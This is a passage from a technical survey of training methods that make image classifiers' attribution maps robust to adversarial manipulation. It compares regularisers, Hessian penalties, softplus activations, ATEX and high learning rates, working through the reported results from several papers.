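$$\max_{x'}\Big[\,\ell(x',y)+\beta\,\big\|\mathrm{IG}(x,x')\big\|_1\Big]$$

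Neither objective measures exactly how much the usual heat map changes. For the earlier toy function *f = x₁x₂*, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives (3, 3) at both (2, 3) and (3, 2), so moving the input from one to the other leaves the map unchanged. But Integrated Gradients from the first input directly to the second gives (2.5, −2.5). These contributions cancel, so the output is 6 at both ends, but the penalty adds their absolute values and comes to 5.

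### The one-layer case

For a model with a single layer, Chen and colleagues proved that their penalty adds nothing to ordinary adversarial training. A small example shows why. Let the weights be *w* = (2, −1), the input *x* = (1, 0.5), the label *y* = +1 and the budget 0.1 per feature. The logistic loss is

$$\ell(x,y)=\ln\!\big(1+e^{-y\langle w,x\rangle}\big)$$

The inner product ⟨*w*, *x*⟩ is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, so the loss is ln(1 + e^−1.5) ≈ 0.201. An attacker raises the loss most by lowering the first feature, which has a positive weight, and raising the second, which has a negative one. The worst input is *x′* = (0.9, 0.6), which reduces the inner product to 1.2 and raises the loss to about 0.263, an increase of 0.062.

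Now attribute this increase to the two features. The loss depends on the input only through ⟨*w*, *x*⟩, so Integrated Gradients divides the increase in proportion to each feature's share of the change in that product. With *Δ = x′ − x*,

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x,x')=\frac{w_i\Delta_i}{\langle w,\Delta\rangle}\,\big(\ell(x')-\ell(x)\big)$$

The first feature contributes −0.2 to the change in the product and the second contributes −0.1, so they receive two thirds and one third of the increase, or about 0.041 and 0.021. Both shares are positive, so their absolute values also sum to 0.062.

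With other perturbations, the attributions do cancel. When *Δ* = (0.05, 0.1), the product stays at 1.5 and the loss does not change, but the attributions are about −0.018 and +0.018. Their sum is zero, while the sum of their absolute values is 0.036. The penalty should detect this kind of perturbation, which ordinary adversarial training misses.

Here, though, it is never the worst perturbation. The sum of absolute values equals the average slope of the loss between the two inputs, multiplied by the sum of |*wᵢΔᵢ*|. Because the loss is convex and never decreases as the margin shrinks, its slope is greatest when every feature moves against the label by the full budget. The sum of |*wᵢΔᵢ*| is also greatest there. So the attack on the attribution and the attack on the prediction pick the same input, and with *λ* = 1 the two training losses are identical:

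$$0.201+0.062=0.263=\ln\!\big(1+e^{-\langle w,x\rangle+\epsilon\|w\|_1}\big)$$

Chen and colleagues take this to mean that adversarial training of a logistic regression also makes its attributions robust. But attacks can't change the gradient map of a linear model, so the penalty mainly controls the loss. The proof does not extend to deep networks, where the gradient changes from one input to the next and the two attacks can produce different images.

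### Making the map resemble the image

In 2020, Singh, Kumari and colleagues, in *Attributional Robustness Training using Input-Gradient Spatial Alignment*, proposed a less direct route. Adversarially trained models tend to have gradient maps that look like the image itself. If a map always resembles its image, and an attack hardly changes the image, the attack can't change the map much either. With *g(x)* for the gradient of the correct class score, the triangle inequality gives

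$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|\le\|g(x+\delta)-(x+\delta)\|+\|g(x)-x\|+\|\delta\|$$

The first two terms on the right measure how far each map is from its own image, and the last is the size of the perturbation. Training that shrinks the first two therefore limits how much the map can change.

The loss they actually use departs from this bound. It replaces distance with cosine distance *d*, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, and it adds the gradient *g\** of the wrong class with the highest score:

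$$L_{\text{attr}}=\log\!\Big(1+e^{\,d(g(x),x)-d(g^{*}(x),x)}\Big)$$

Minimising this loss pulls the correct class's map towards the image and pushes the rival class's map away from it. The inner step searches for three rounds to find the perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer step then trains on the perturbed image, with the usual classification loss added.

In their supplementary material, Singh and colleagues compare training losses on CIFAR-10 by measuring the overlap of the top 100 pixels before and after an attack on Integrated Gradients. A model trained to reduce the change in the gradient map directly reached 74.8%, while one trained on the distance between map and image, as in the bound, reached only 68.4%. Cosine distance raised the figure to 91.3%, and the full loss to 92.9%. The bound therefore cannot explain most of the method's success, because minimising it as derived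 worked worse than minimising the change itself. Singh and colleagues think cosine distance helped because it ignores the difference in scale between images and gradients.

A map that resembles the image also depends on which parts of the image are bright. Ivankay and colleagues point out that a black pixel has the value zero, so it adds nothing to the product of image and gradient, whatever its gradient is. Most pixels in pictures of digits are black, and the loss barely constrains their gradients. Rescaling pixel values from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] would push the gradients of those pixels towards negative values. In their tests, the rescaling brought almost no improvement.

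### Keeping the order or the angle

Tests usually score attribution maps by how they rank the pixels, but ranks change in jumps, so gradient-based training can't optimise them directly. Two of the methods replace the ranks with a smooth measure.

Ivankay and colleagues chose Pearson correlation, the ordinary correlation between two lists of scores. Their regulariser turns a correlation *ρ* into a loss between 0 and 1:

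$$D\big(h(\tilde{x}),h(x)\big)=1-\frac{\rho+1}{2}$$

They apply it to Integrated Gradients maps with a black baseline, so training compares the same kind of map that a user would see. AAT uses the first nested objective and protects only attributions, while AdvAAT uses the second and also protects predictions. The general form would also work with other smooth attribution methods, or with a map supplied by a person as the target.

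Wang and Kong, in *Exploiting the Relationship Between Kendall’s Rank Correlation and Cosine Similarity*, argued in 2022 for the angle between the two maps. Their integrated gradient regulariser (IGR) adds this term to an existing form of adversarial training:

$$\lambda\,\Big(1-\cos\big(\mathrm{IG}(x),\mathrm{IG}(\tilde{x})\big)\Big)$$

Three pixels scored (3, 2, 1) illustrate their case against absolute differences. Raising all the scores by 20% gives (3.6, 2.4, 1.2). The absolute differences add up to 1.2, but the order is unchanged, and both cosine similarity and Kendall's *τ* equal 1. Changing the original scores to (2.4, 2.6, 1) gives the same total difference, so a penalty on absolute differences is the same for both changes, even though the second swaps the two most important pixels and lowers Kendall's *τ* to 1/3.

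Cosine similarity does separate them, but only barely, as it is still 0.97 in the second case. Wang and Kong proved that, under assumptions about how one map can turn into another, a higher cosine similarity goes with a Kendall's *τ* that is at least as high on average, though this isn't guaranteed for each map. They also object that Pearson correlation, which subtracts each map's mean first, becomes unstable when the scores in a map barely vary.

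IGR differs from the other methods in its inner step, which reuses the images that adversarial training has already produced to attack the prediction. Wang and Kong did this to save time, instead of searching for the image that most reduces the cosine similarity. The regulariser therefore keeps the map steady at images that were not chosen for their effect on the map.

### Shaping the map and weighting its changes

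In *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness*, Sarkar, Sarkar and Balasubramanian (2020) added assumptions about what a good attribution map looks like. They wanted the map of the correct class to be concentrated on a few pixels and the map of the most likely wrong class to be spread evenly, because objects usually fill a small part of an image.

Their contrastive term converts the two Integrated Gradients maps into probability distributions over pixels, *P_y* for the correct class and *P_r* for the rival. It compares both with the uniform distribution *U*, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two distributions differ:

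$$L_{\text{contrast}}=\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,P_r)-\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,P_y)$$

Minimising the first part flattens the rival class's map, and minimising the second concentrates the correct class's map. Neither part compares the map before the attack with the map after it.

The attribution-change term does make that comparison, and it penalises some changes more than others. If a pixel's score moves towards the opposite sign, the penalty is the size of the change. If the score moves further in its original direction, the penalty is the size of the change multiplied by the original score. For example, if a pixel's score falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the penalty is 0.1. If it rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. The same rise from a score of 0.05 gives a penalty of only 0.005. Sarkar and colleagues reasoned that strengthening a pixel's existing role does little harm, but that changes to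 important pixels matter more than changes to unimportant ones.

To derive this term, they treat the difference between two ordinary Integrated Gradients maps as equal to Integrated Gradients from one image to the other. The toy function above shows that the individual scores can differ, even though their totals always agree.

The inner step maximises the classification loss plus the absolute values of IG(*x*, *x′*), as in Chen and colleagues' IG-SUM-NORM. It omits both new terms because the contrastive term would require a second set of Integrated Gradients in every round. The outer step then applies the new terms to an image chosen to maximise a different objective.

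Gali, Sarkar and Balasubramanian, two of whom worked on the earlier research, later warned in *Empowering a Robust Model with Stable and Object-Aligned Explanations* that penalties on changes in Integrated Gradients can push a model towards sparse, nearly black maps that are stable because there is little in them to change. They proposed adding a second penalty that keeps the maps close to those of an adversarially trained "teacher" model.

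### How far the training and test attacks coincided

All five papers tested their models with the top-*k* attack of Ghorbani and colleagues on Integrated Gradients, and reported top-*k* overlap and Kendall's *τ*. The table gives one main top-*k* overlap result from each paper. "Ordinary" means a model with no defence, and "adversarial" means a model given standard adversarial training.

| Method | Data | Attack in training | Attack in testing | Score | Main result and baselines |
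|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, IG-SUM-NORM | Digits, clothing, traffic signs, flowers | Raises loss plus absolute IG(*x*, *x′*); 7 to 40 rounds | Top-*k*, 50 to 100 rounds | Top-100 overlap (top-1,000 for flowers), Kendall's *τ* | Flowers: 66.3%; ordinary 8.1%, adversarial 55.9% |
| Singh and colleagues | CIFAR-10, house numbers, traffic signs, flowers | Reduces alignment of gradient map and image; 3 rounds | Top-*k*, 50 or 100 rounds | As above | CIFAR-10: 92.9%; ordinary 40.3%, adversarial 69.0% |
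| Ivankay and colleagues, AdvAAT | Digits, clothing, CIFAR-10, traffic signs, part of ImageNet | Raises loss and lowers Pearson correlation; 7 rounds | Top-*k*, 7 rounds | Top-50 to top-300 overlap, Kendall's *τ* | CIFAR-10: 90%; ordinary 17%, adversarial 66% |
| Sarkar and colleagues | Digits, clothing, traffic signs, flowers | Raises loss plus absolute IG(*x*, *x′*); 7 to 40 rounds | Top-*k*, 50 to 100 rounds | As for Chen and colleagues | Flowers: 69.5%; ordinary 8.1%, adversarial 55.9% |
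| Wang and Kong, IGR with TRADES | Digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 | Changes the prediction only | Top-*k*, 200 rounds | Top-100 overlap (top-1,000 for CIFAR-10), Kendall's *τ* | CIFAR-10: 80.3%; ordinary 46.7%, TRADES alone 78.3% |

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the model's outputs for clean and attacked images.

The training and test attacks were closest in Ivankay and colleagues' work. Both attacks targeted Integrated Gradients with the same number of rounds, step size and budget. The training attack lowers the Pearson correlation between the maps, whereas the test attack lowers the total score of the top pixels. AdvAAT's training attack also raises the classification loss and continues if the predicted class changes, while the test attack stops if it does.

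Chen and colleagues used the same budget in both attacks but changed the objective and gave the test attack more rounds. On flower images, the training attack ran for 7 rounds and the test attack for 100. The training attack had no condition on the predicted class, whereas the test attack was designed only to alter the map while preserving the prediction. They ran the test attack three times on each image and kept the result with the lowest Kendall's *τ*. Sarkar and colleagues used nearly the same pair of attacks. Gali and colleagues also followed this pattern, and state explicitly that their training and test attacks differ.

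The training and test attacks differed more for Singh and colleagues, who used the same budget of 8/255 for both but trained on plain gradients and tested on Integrated Gradients. Wang and Kong's training attack does not use attributions, so their test measures whether training against attacks on the prediction also protects against attacks on the attribution map.

None of the five papers reported results against exactly the attack used in training, so the models' weights cannot simply have fitted the attack used in the test. But researchers also make choices by hand, and these can fit a test without any gradient passing through it. Chen and colleagues tried three weights for their regulariser and kept the one that gave the best attribution robustness. They chose the number of points for Integrated Gradients in a similar way. Their main comparison repeats the digit results from the chosen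 setting, so they used the same measurements to select the setting and to report its performance. Singh and colleagues likewise chose the form of their loss by comparing results on CIFAR-10 under this attack.

### What the authors' own results showed

Chen et al. and Sarkar et al. used the same small networks and test settings, so their top-*k* overlaps can be compared in one table.

| Images | Ordinary | Adversarial | IG-SUM-NORM | Sarkar and colleagues |
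|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 46.6% | 62.6% | 72.5% | 81.0% |
| Clothing | 39.0% | 46.1% | 72.1% | 81.5% |
| Traffic signs | 54.2% | 68.9% | 74.0% | 77.2% |
| Flowers | 8.1% | 55.9% | 66.3% | 69.5% |

Much of the gain comes from adversarial training. On flowers, it accounts for 48 of the 58 percentage points between the ordinary model and IG-SUM-NORM. Clothing is the exception, where it accounts for 7 of the 33 points. The differences in Kendall's *τ* are smaller. By that score, IG-NORM without adversarial training did slightly worse than adversarial training on both clothing and flowers.

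The last column may not be comparable with the others. Sarkar and colleagues describe their figures as medians, but their baselines match the figures that Chen and colleagues describe as averages. If both descriptions are right, the table compares medians with averages, which could explain part of the gap between the last two columns. Each of Sarkar and colleagues' two terms achieved most of the improvement by itself. On clothing, the contrastive term alone reached 78.8% and the attribution-change term alone reached 79.1%.

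Differences between networks can be larger than differences between methods. Singh and colleagues compared their wide residual network with results copied from Chen and colleagues' smaller one. On flowers, the wide network reached 38.2% overlap with ordinary training, compared with 8.1% for the small one. With adversarial training it reached 80.8%, far above IG-SUM-NORM's 66.3% and slightly above the 79.8% of Singh and colleagues' own method. Their method was clearly ahead on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. On house numbers, its overlap was 61.4%, hardly better than an ordinary model's 60.4%, though Kendall's *τ* rose from 0.57 to 0.73.

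Attribution robustness also depends on the starting weights. Ivankay and colleagues trained the same digit classifier with seven common ways of setting the initial weights, and attacked its plain gradient maps. All the adversarially trained copies were about 99% accurate on clean images, but their top-*k* overlaps ranged from 0.11 to 0.40. With AAT, the range was 0.30 to 0.39. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the overlap also varied with the number of points used to approximate Integrated Gradients. For IG-NORM on digits, it was 71.4% with 50 points, 63.6% with 60 and 59.7% with 100. A finer approximation should follow the intended objective more closely, so this pattern looks more like unstable training than a property of the regulariser.

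Chen and colleagues also report that, at the end of training on digits, the classification loss was typically about 1, while the penalty was still between 10 and 20. Training was more erratic with deeper networks, which they connect with the second derivatives. The regulariser improved the measured robustness even though training left the penalty far from zero.

An attack can still change a model's prediction when training has protected its map. Ivankay and colleagues' AAT reached an overlap of 0.76 on digits, but an attack on the prediction reduced the same model's accuracy to 0%. AdvAAT kept 77.1% accuracy under that attack, with an overlap of 0.77. Both methods had lower accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, with 73.7% for AAT and 72.2% for AdvAAT, compared with 89.9% for ordinary training. When Singh and colleagues added the classification loss to their method's inner search, accuracy under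 attack rose from 37.6% to 52.3%, but the overlap fell from 92.9% to 74.2%.

Wang and Kong reran several of the earlier methods on the same networks as their own. On digits, TRADES with IGR had an overlap of 56.1%, compared with 51.7% for AdvAAT, 41.5% for IG-SUM-NORM and 32.2% for ordinary training. Singh and colleagues' method reached only 30.4%, below ordinary training, which is consistent with Ivankay and colleagues' objection about black pixels. On CIFAR-10, IGR raised the overlap of TRADES by just two points. Wang and Kong write that IGR improved every form of adversarial training on both scores, but their table contains exceptions. On digits, adding IGR to standard adversarial training lowered the overlap from 34.4% to 33.4% and also lowered Kendall's *τ*.

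A few of the tests in these papers went beyond the usual one, and the results are mostly evidence against the models having learned to resist only a single procedure. Chen and colleagues attacked the plain gradient maps of models trained to protect Integrated Gradients. IG-SUM-NORM beat adversarial training by 5 to 14 percentage points on digits, traffic signs and flowers, but lost on clothing (54.9% against 58.4%). Singh and colleagues tested their model on CIFAR-10 with the targeted attack of Dombrowski and colleagues, using the maps of other images as targets. Their model kept an overlap of 70.6% with its original maps, compared with 31.8% for adversarial training. It was also ahead at all four budgets tested, from 2/255 to 12/255.

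The advantage of Singh and colleagues' model was smaller for an attribution method less closely related to its training loss. When they attacked plain gradients, which the loss acts on directly, their model's overlap was 76.1% and the adversarially trained model's was 54.8%. For GradSHAP, which estimates SHAP scores from gradients, the figures were 48.3% and 45.1%.

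## Regularisers that smooth the model or use random perturbations

A defender can also make a model less curved, so that its gradient map can change less, or train it on random perturbations. Both approaches avoid the compute-intensive inner search of the nested objective.

### How curvature limits the change in a map

Ghorbani and colleagues approximated the change in a gradient map by *Hδ*, using the curvature at the original image. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, add up the curvature along the whole path from the original input to the attacked one, which makes the formula exact. For a straight path,

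$$h(x+\delta)-h(x)=\int_0^1 H(x+t\delta)\,\delta\;dt$$

If the size of *H* never exceeds *H\** along the path, then

$$\|h(x+\delta)-h(x)\|\le H^{*}\,\|\delta\|$$

Size here means the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The inequality holds for every perturbation, however the attacker found it. But *H\** must cover every point the attacker can reach, and training can check only some of them.

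Part of a network's curvature comes from its activation functions. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Softplus is a rounded version of the same function:

$$\sigma_\beta(z)=\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\!\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big)$$

The second derivative of softplus is at most *β*/4, which is 2 when *β* = 8, so an input step of 0.03 changes the slope by at most 0.06. Going from −0.015 to 0.015, for example, raises the slope from 0.47 to 0.53, whereas a ReLU's slope goes from 0 to 1. Softplus with a high *β* gives much less protection. With *β* = 100, the same step raises the slope from 0.18 to 0.82.

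The rest of the curvature comes from the weights. For a fully connected softplus network with *L* layers and weight matrices *W_l*, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that

$$\|H\|\le\frac{\beta}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{L}\Big(\prod_{l=1}^{m}\|W_l\|^2\prod_{l=m+1}^{L}\|W_l\|\Big)$$

Halving *β* halves this bound. Halving all the weights of a three-layer network divides the bound by at least 16, because every term contains at least four weight factors. ReLU networks correspond to an infinite *β*, so the bound is useless for them. But the jump in their gradient at each kink still depends on the weights, so smaller weights help there too.

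### Softplus, weight decay and Hessian penalties

The bound suggests three ways to train a model. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update and costs almost nothing. Training with softplus in place of ReLU is also cheap. (In their 2019 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues had made this replacement only after training, to compute the maps.) The third way adds the curvature itself to the loss, summed over the training images:

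$$\ell_{\text{total}}=\ell+\zeta\sum_{x}\|H(x)\|^2$$

Computing *H* exactly takes one backward pass through the network for each input value, or 3,072 passes for a small colour image. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) therefore used the exact penalty only on three tabular datasets. Dombrowski and colleagues instead estimate the penalty by drawing a random vector *v* with independent standard normal entries and computing *Hv*, which takes two backward passes. On average, the squared length of *Hv* equals the squared Frobenius norm of *H*. For the toy function *f = x₁x₂*, *H* has two entries of 1 and two of 0, so its squared Frobenius norm is 2. *Hv* is (*v₂*, *v₁*), whose squared length also averages 2. In their networks, a single random vector gave an estimate within about 6% of the true norm.

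They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with many combinations of the three methods. The table shows some of these combinations. The last column gives the Pearson correlation between the gradient maps of an image before and after adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range.

| Weight decay | Activation | Hessian penalty *ζ* | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
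| None | ReLU | None | 85.8% | 0.32 |
| 0.0005 | ReLU | None | 88.6% | 0.45 |
| 0.005 | ReLU | None | 86.1% | 0.62 |
| None | Softplus, *β* = 10 | None | 85.6% | 0.34 |
| 0.0005 | Softplus, *β* = 10 | None | 88.8% | 0.49 |
| 0.0005 | Softplus, *β* = 1 | None | 86.8% | 0.63 |
| 0.0005 | Softplus, *β* = 10 | 0.00001 | 87.6% | 0.83 |
| 0.0005 | Softplus, *β* = 10 | 0.01 | 82.7% | 0.90 |

Softplus with *β* = 10 had almost no effect by itself. The Hessian penalty had the largest effect, and a moderate penalty lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Combining all three techniques also improved other attribution methods, raising the correlation from 0.53 to 0.82 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.91 to 0.98 for layer-wise relevance propagation.

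A low *β* ensures a smooth network only if the weights also stay small. A softplus network with *β* = 10 computes the same function as one with *β* = 1 whose first-layer weights are ten times larger and last-layer weights ten times smaller. Training could therefore have undone the smoothing by enlarging the weights. Dombrowski and colleagues checked and found that the average weight size stayed roughly the same regardless of *β*.

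A more serious problem is that the paper includes no attack on these models. It calls the noisy images adversarially perturbed, but the noise was random, with no search for harmful perturbations. To a first approximation, the average squared change in a gradient map under Gaussian noise is proportional to the squared Frobenius norm of *H*, which is the quantity the penalty minimises. The test therefore measured almost the same thing as the training loss.

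Two models whose Hessians have the same Frobenius norm can also differ in how vulnerable they are to attack. Suppose one model's Hessian has one eigenvalue of 10 and the rest zero, so its output curves strongly in one direction and not at all in the others. Another model's Hessian has 100 eigenvalues of 1. Both Hessians have a Frobenius norm of 10, so the models incur the same penalty, and random noise changes their maps equally on average. But an attacker who finds the first model's curved direction can change its map ten times as much as they could change the second model's with a perturbation of the same length.

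### Penalising the largest eigenvalue

In *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) target that worst direction with Smooth Surface Regularization (SSR), which adds the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian to the training loss. For small perturbations, the gradient changes by at most the absolute value of this eigenvalue times the length of the perturbation.

They wanted to keep ReLU networks, whose class scores have zero second derivatives almost everywhere. So they use the Hessian of the training loss. Softmax, the function that turns class scores into probabilities, makes the loss curve even where the scores are straight lines. The Hessian is then

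$$\tilde{H}=W\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\big)W^{\top}$$

where the columns of *W* are the input gradients of the class scores and *p* is the list of class probabilities. On CIFAR-10 this matrix has 3,072 rows and columns. Because there are only ten classes, though, its nonzero eigenvalues are also those of a matrix with ten rows and columns, which is quick to analyse.

The shortcut leaves out some of the curvature. With two classes, the largest eigenvalue is *p*(1 − *p*) times the squared distance between the two class gradients, where *p* is the probability of the first class. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.99 makes the penalty about 25 times smaller without changing either gradient. The penalty also ignores sudden jumps in the gradients near the image, even though an attacker could exploit them.

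Unlike Dombrowski and colleagues, Wang and colleagues tested their models with real attacks. They ran 50 rounds of the top-*k* attack and of the 2019 attack that imitates a chosen map, on 500 CIFAR-10 images at budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16. They report areas under a curve across the four budgets, which the table converts into average overlaps of the top 20 pixels for gradient maps multiplied by the image.

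| Training | Hours per epoch | Training accuracy | Top-*k* attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | 17% | 16% |
| SSR | 0.18 | 81.2% | 23% | 27% |
| Adversarial | 0.24 | 82.9% | 14% | 35% |
| IG-NORM | 0.44 | 49.5% | 52% | 85% |

SSR did better than adversarial training under the first attack and worse under the second, so a study that used only one of these attacks would have ranked the two methods differently depending on which it chose. IG-NORM kept its maps far more stable than the other methods did, but it misclassified half of its training images. It was also so sensitive to its starting weights that Wang and colleagues reported the best of several attempts.

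### Random steps in place of attacks

In *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021) introduce Adversarial Training on EXplanations (ATEX), which controls the attribution map without differentiating it. It relies on two properties of the gradient. The gradient is the direction in which the output rises fastest, and small moves at right angles to it leave the output almost unchanged. If a model's output stays constant throughout a neighbourhood in every direction at right angles to a vector *φ*, its gradient there must point along *φ*.

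ATEX starts with a trained model *f* and trains a new model *g* as follows.

1. Take a training image *x* and compute *φ* by averaging the gradients of *f* over noisy copies of it, a technique called SmoothGrad.
2. Move a random distance along *φ*, forwards or backwards, and record the output of *f* at this new point.
3. From there, move a random distance in a random direction at right angles to *φ*.
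4. Train *g* to give the recorded output at the final point, and to match *f* at *x*.

With two pixels and *φ* = (3, 4), the only direction at right angles to *φ* is (4, −3) or its opposite. If *g* is constant in that direction, its gradient must be a multiple of (3, 4). The multiple can vary, but the relative importance of the pixels stays the same. An image of a handwritten digit with 784 pixels has 783 independent directions at right angles to *φ*, and each training sample tests one random mixture of them. The method needs only outputs and ordinary gradients, so it avoids computing second derivatives.

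ATEX involves no adversary, despite its name. Tang and colleagues compared it with softplus networks on images of digits and clothing, using an untargeted attack that lowers the scores of the 50 most important pixels and a targeted one that raises the scores in a random square of 5 by 5 pixels. On clothing, under the untargeted attack, ATEX raised the top-*k* overlap from 0.67 to 0.75 at a budget of 0.02 and from 0.48 to 0.70 at a budget of 0.08. Its accuracy was 88.4% at the smaller budget and 87.0% at the larger. The gains were smaller on digits, and ATEX did slightly worse than softplus alone under the weakest targeted attack (0.70 against 0.73).

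The cosine robust criterion (CRC), which Joo and colleagues proposed in 2023, does compare maps. As Baniecki and Biecek describe this approach, training minimises the cosine distance between gradients at inputs sampled near the training inputs. In symbols, with *x′* for the sampled neighbour of *x*, the penalty has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla f(x),\nabla f(x')\big)\Big]$$

This resembles Wang and Kong's IGR, except that their neighbours come from an attack on the prediction. It is also close to a Hessian penalty. For a small random step *δ*, the cosine distance is approximately

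$$\frac{\|(H\delta)_{\perp}\|^2}{2\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}$$

where the symbol ⊥ marks the part of *Hδ* at right angles to the gradient. The penalty therefore measures how far the gradient turns relative to its length, and it ignores curvature that only makes the gradient longer or shorter. Training must differentiate the gradients again with respect to the weights, so CRC doesn't share ATEX's saving.

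### What leaving out the attack achieves

Softplus, weight decay, the Hessian penalty, SSR, ATEX and CRC do not use an attack during training. This removes one route to overfitting, because the weights cannot adapt to a particular attack's perturbations.

The choice of settings can still fit a defence to the attack used to test it, as with the earlier regularisers. Tang and colleagues trained a separate ATEX model for each attack budget, with the random distances set equal to that budget. On digits, ATEX's overlap under the untargeted attack was higher at a budget of 0.08 than at 0.02 (0.81 against 0.76), presumably because the model for the larger budget had trained on larger steps. In practice, a defender would not know the attacker's budget in advance. Hahnemann and colleagues later tested both ATEX and CRC against stronger attacks.

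Random steps rarely point in the most harmful direction, so ATEX and CRC can also reach a low training loss while a few directions remain dangerous. Attack-based training partly avoids this problem. The Hessian penalty and SSR have a similar weakness, because they measure curvature only at the training images, but the path bound requires low curvature everywhere between the original input and the attacked one.

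### Smoothing through the learning rate

In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) argue that a model can gain much of this robustness without any regulariser if the learning rate is high enough. The learning rate *η* sets how much each training step changes the weights.

The first part of their argument concerns the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. For a single weight *w* and the loss *aw²*/2, each update at learning rate *η* multiplies *w* by 1 − *ηa*. If *ηa* is greater than 2, every step overshoots the minimum by more than the last and training diverges, so training can settle only where the curvature *a* is below 2/*η*. A learning rate of 0.005 allows a curvature of up to 400, while a rate of 0.5 allows only 4. Earlier work had derived a similar limit for networks trained by stochastic gradient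 descent, the standard method of updating weights from small batches of data.

The second part connects weights with inputs. A network's first layer multiplies the input by weights, so a model that reacts weakly to changes in its weights tends to react weakly to changes in its input. With *H_x* and *H_θ* for the Hessians with respect to the input and the weights, the two parts combine into

$$\lambda_{\max}(H_x)\;\lesssim\;\frac{\mathrm{tr}(H_\theta)}{c}\;\le\;\frac{2}{c\,\eta}$$

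Here *λ*max is the largest eigenvalue and tr is the sum of the eigenvalues. The number *c* is large if each layer's signal is strong compared with its weights and its sensitivity to the input.

Mehrpanah and colleagues assume that training is stable and close to convergence, that the loss is twice differentiable in both weights and inputs, and that *c* does not fall as the learning rate rises. They checked the last assumption on a three-layer network trained on MNIST, where *c* rose with the learning rate. The result concerns averages over the randomness of training, so it can fail for an individual pair of models. The derivation also uses a constant learning rate and a squared loss, but the learning rate in the experiments slowly decays.

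Even with these assumptions, the proof shows only that a higher learning rate lowers the upper bound on curvature. The curvature itself could still rise, for example from 1 to 3 while the bound falls from 400 to 4. Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that the distance between the curvature and its bound shrinks as the learning rate rises. That works against their conclusion, because the bound can then fall without the curvature falling. The case for the method therefore depends on the experiments.

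### The comparison on Imagenette

In their main experiments, Mehrpanah and colleagues trained two networks from scratch on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The networks were ResNet50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and processes them together. For ResNet50, the high learning rate was 0.5, a hundred times the ordinary 0.005. The transformer became unstable when every layer used a high rate, so they set the final layer's rate ten times lower than the rest. They stopped training when the training loss reached a set level, so that the models they compared fitted the data about equally well.

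The sensitivity score is the largest distance an attack finds between the maps before and after it perturbs the input, with both maps scaled to length 1. It ranges from 0 for maps that point in the same direction to 2 for opposite ones. A score of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees, and 0.10 to about 6 degrees. The table gives averages for plain gradient maps over 500 images.

| Method | Extra training cost | ResNet50: accuracy | ResNet50: sensitivity | ViT-B/16: accuracy | ViT-B/16: sensitivity |
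|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smooth activation, during training | None | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth activation, swapped in afterwards | None | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Penalty on the input gradient | About 4 times slower | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | A second backward pass | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | A second backward pass | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
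| High learning rate | None | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

Sharpness-aware minimisation perturbs the weights during training, much as adversarial training perturbs the inputs. The penalty on the input gradient dates from 1992 and is a special case of Chen and colleagues' later method.

The high learning rate came close to the best accuracy and matched the lowest sensitivity of any ResNet50 that still worked, with no extra computation. The model with a sensitivity of 0.00 had an accuracy of 10%, which is what random guessing achieves with ten classes. Mehrpanah and colleagues had trained it with ReLUs, then replaced each one with a softplus with *β* = 1. That function returns 0.69 at zero, where a ReLU returns 0, so the change disrupted the signal that each layer passed on. The paper's overall ranking, which adds up the ranks for accuracy, sensitivity, computation and number of settings, places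 this method above ordinary training.

The comparison also favours the high learning rate in some respects. The adversarial training for ResNet50 used a budget of 0.0001, far below the 8/255 in many of the earlier papers, so it was a weak baseline. The attack on gradient maps ran for 10 rounds, although Hahnemann and colleagues found that forged maps kept improving for about 200. Results also varied widely across images. For the ResNet50 with the high learning rate, the standard deviation was 0.24, more than twice the mean.

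Mehrpanah and colleagues also compute their maps from log-probabilities, so that an attacker can use second derivatives without first replacing the ReLUs. As in SSR, these derivatives include the curvature of softmax but not the kinks in the ReLUs. In a ReLU network with only two classes, the map's direction would be constant between kinks, so the attack would have no gradient to follow. With ten classes, the direction can vary between kinks, but a search that also used a smooth substitute for the ReLU might find larger changes.

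Results on other data were mixed. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the high learning rate reduced sensitivity from 0.35 to 0.24, but adversarial training reduced it to 0.18 and softplus training to 0.08. For Integrated Gradients on the same network, the high learning rate raised sensitivity from 0.11 to 0.14. On STL10, a dataset with fewer labelled images, the high learning rate reduced the sensitivity of a small vision transformer only slightly, from 0.69 to 0.65.

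On Imagenette, the methods compared differently under random noise than under the attack. With ResNet50, sharpness-aware minimisation and the high learning rate both had a sensitivity of 0.15 under random noise. Under the attack, sensitivity was 0.30 with sharpness-aware minimisation and 0.10 with the high learning rate.

### Why the gains often miss attention maps

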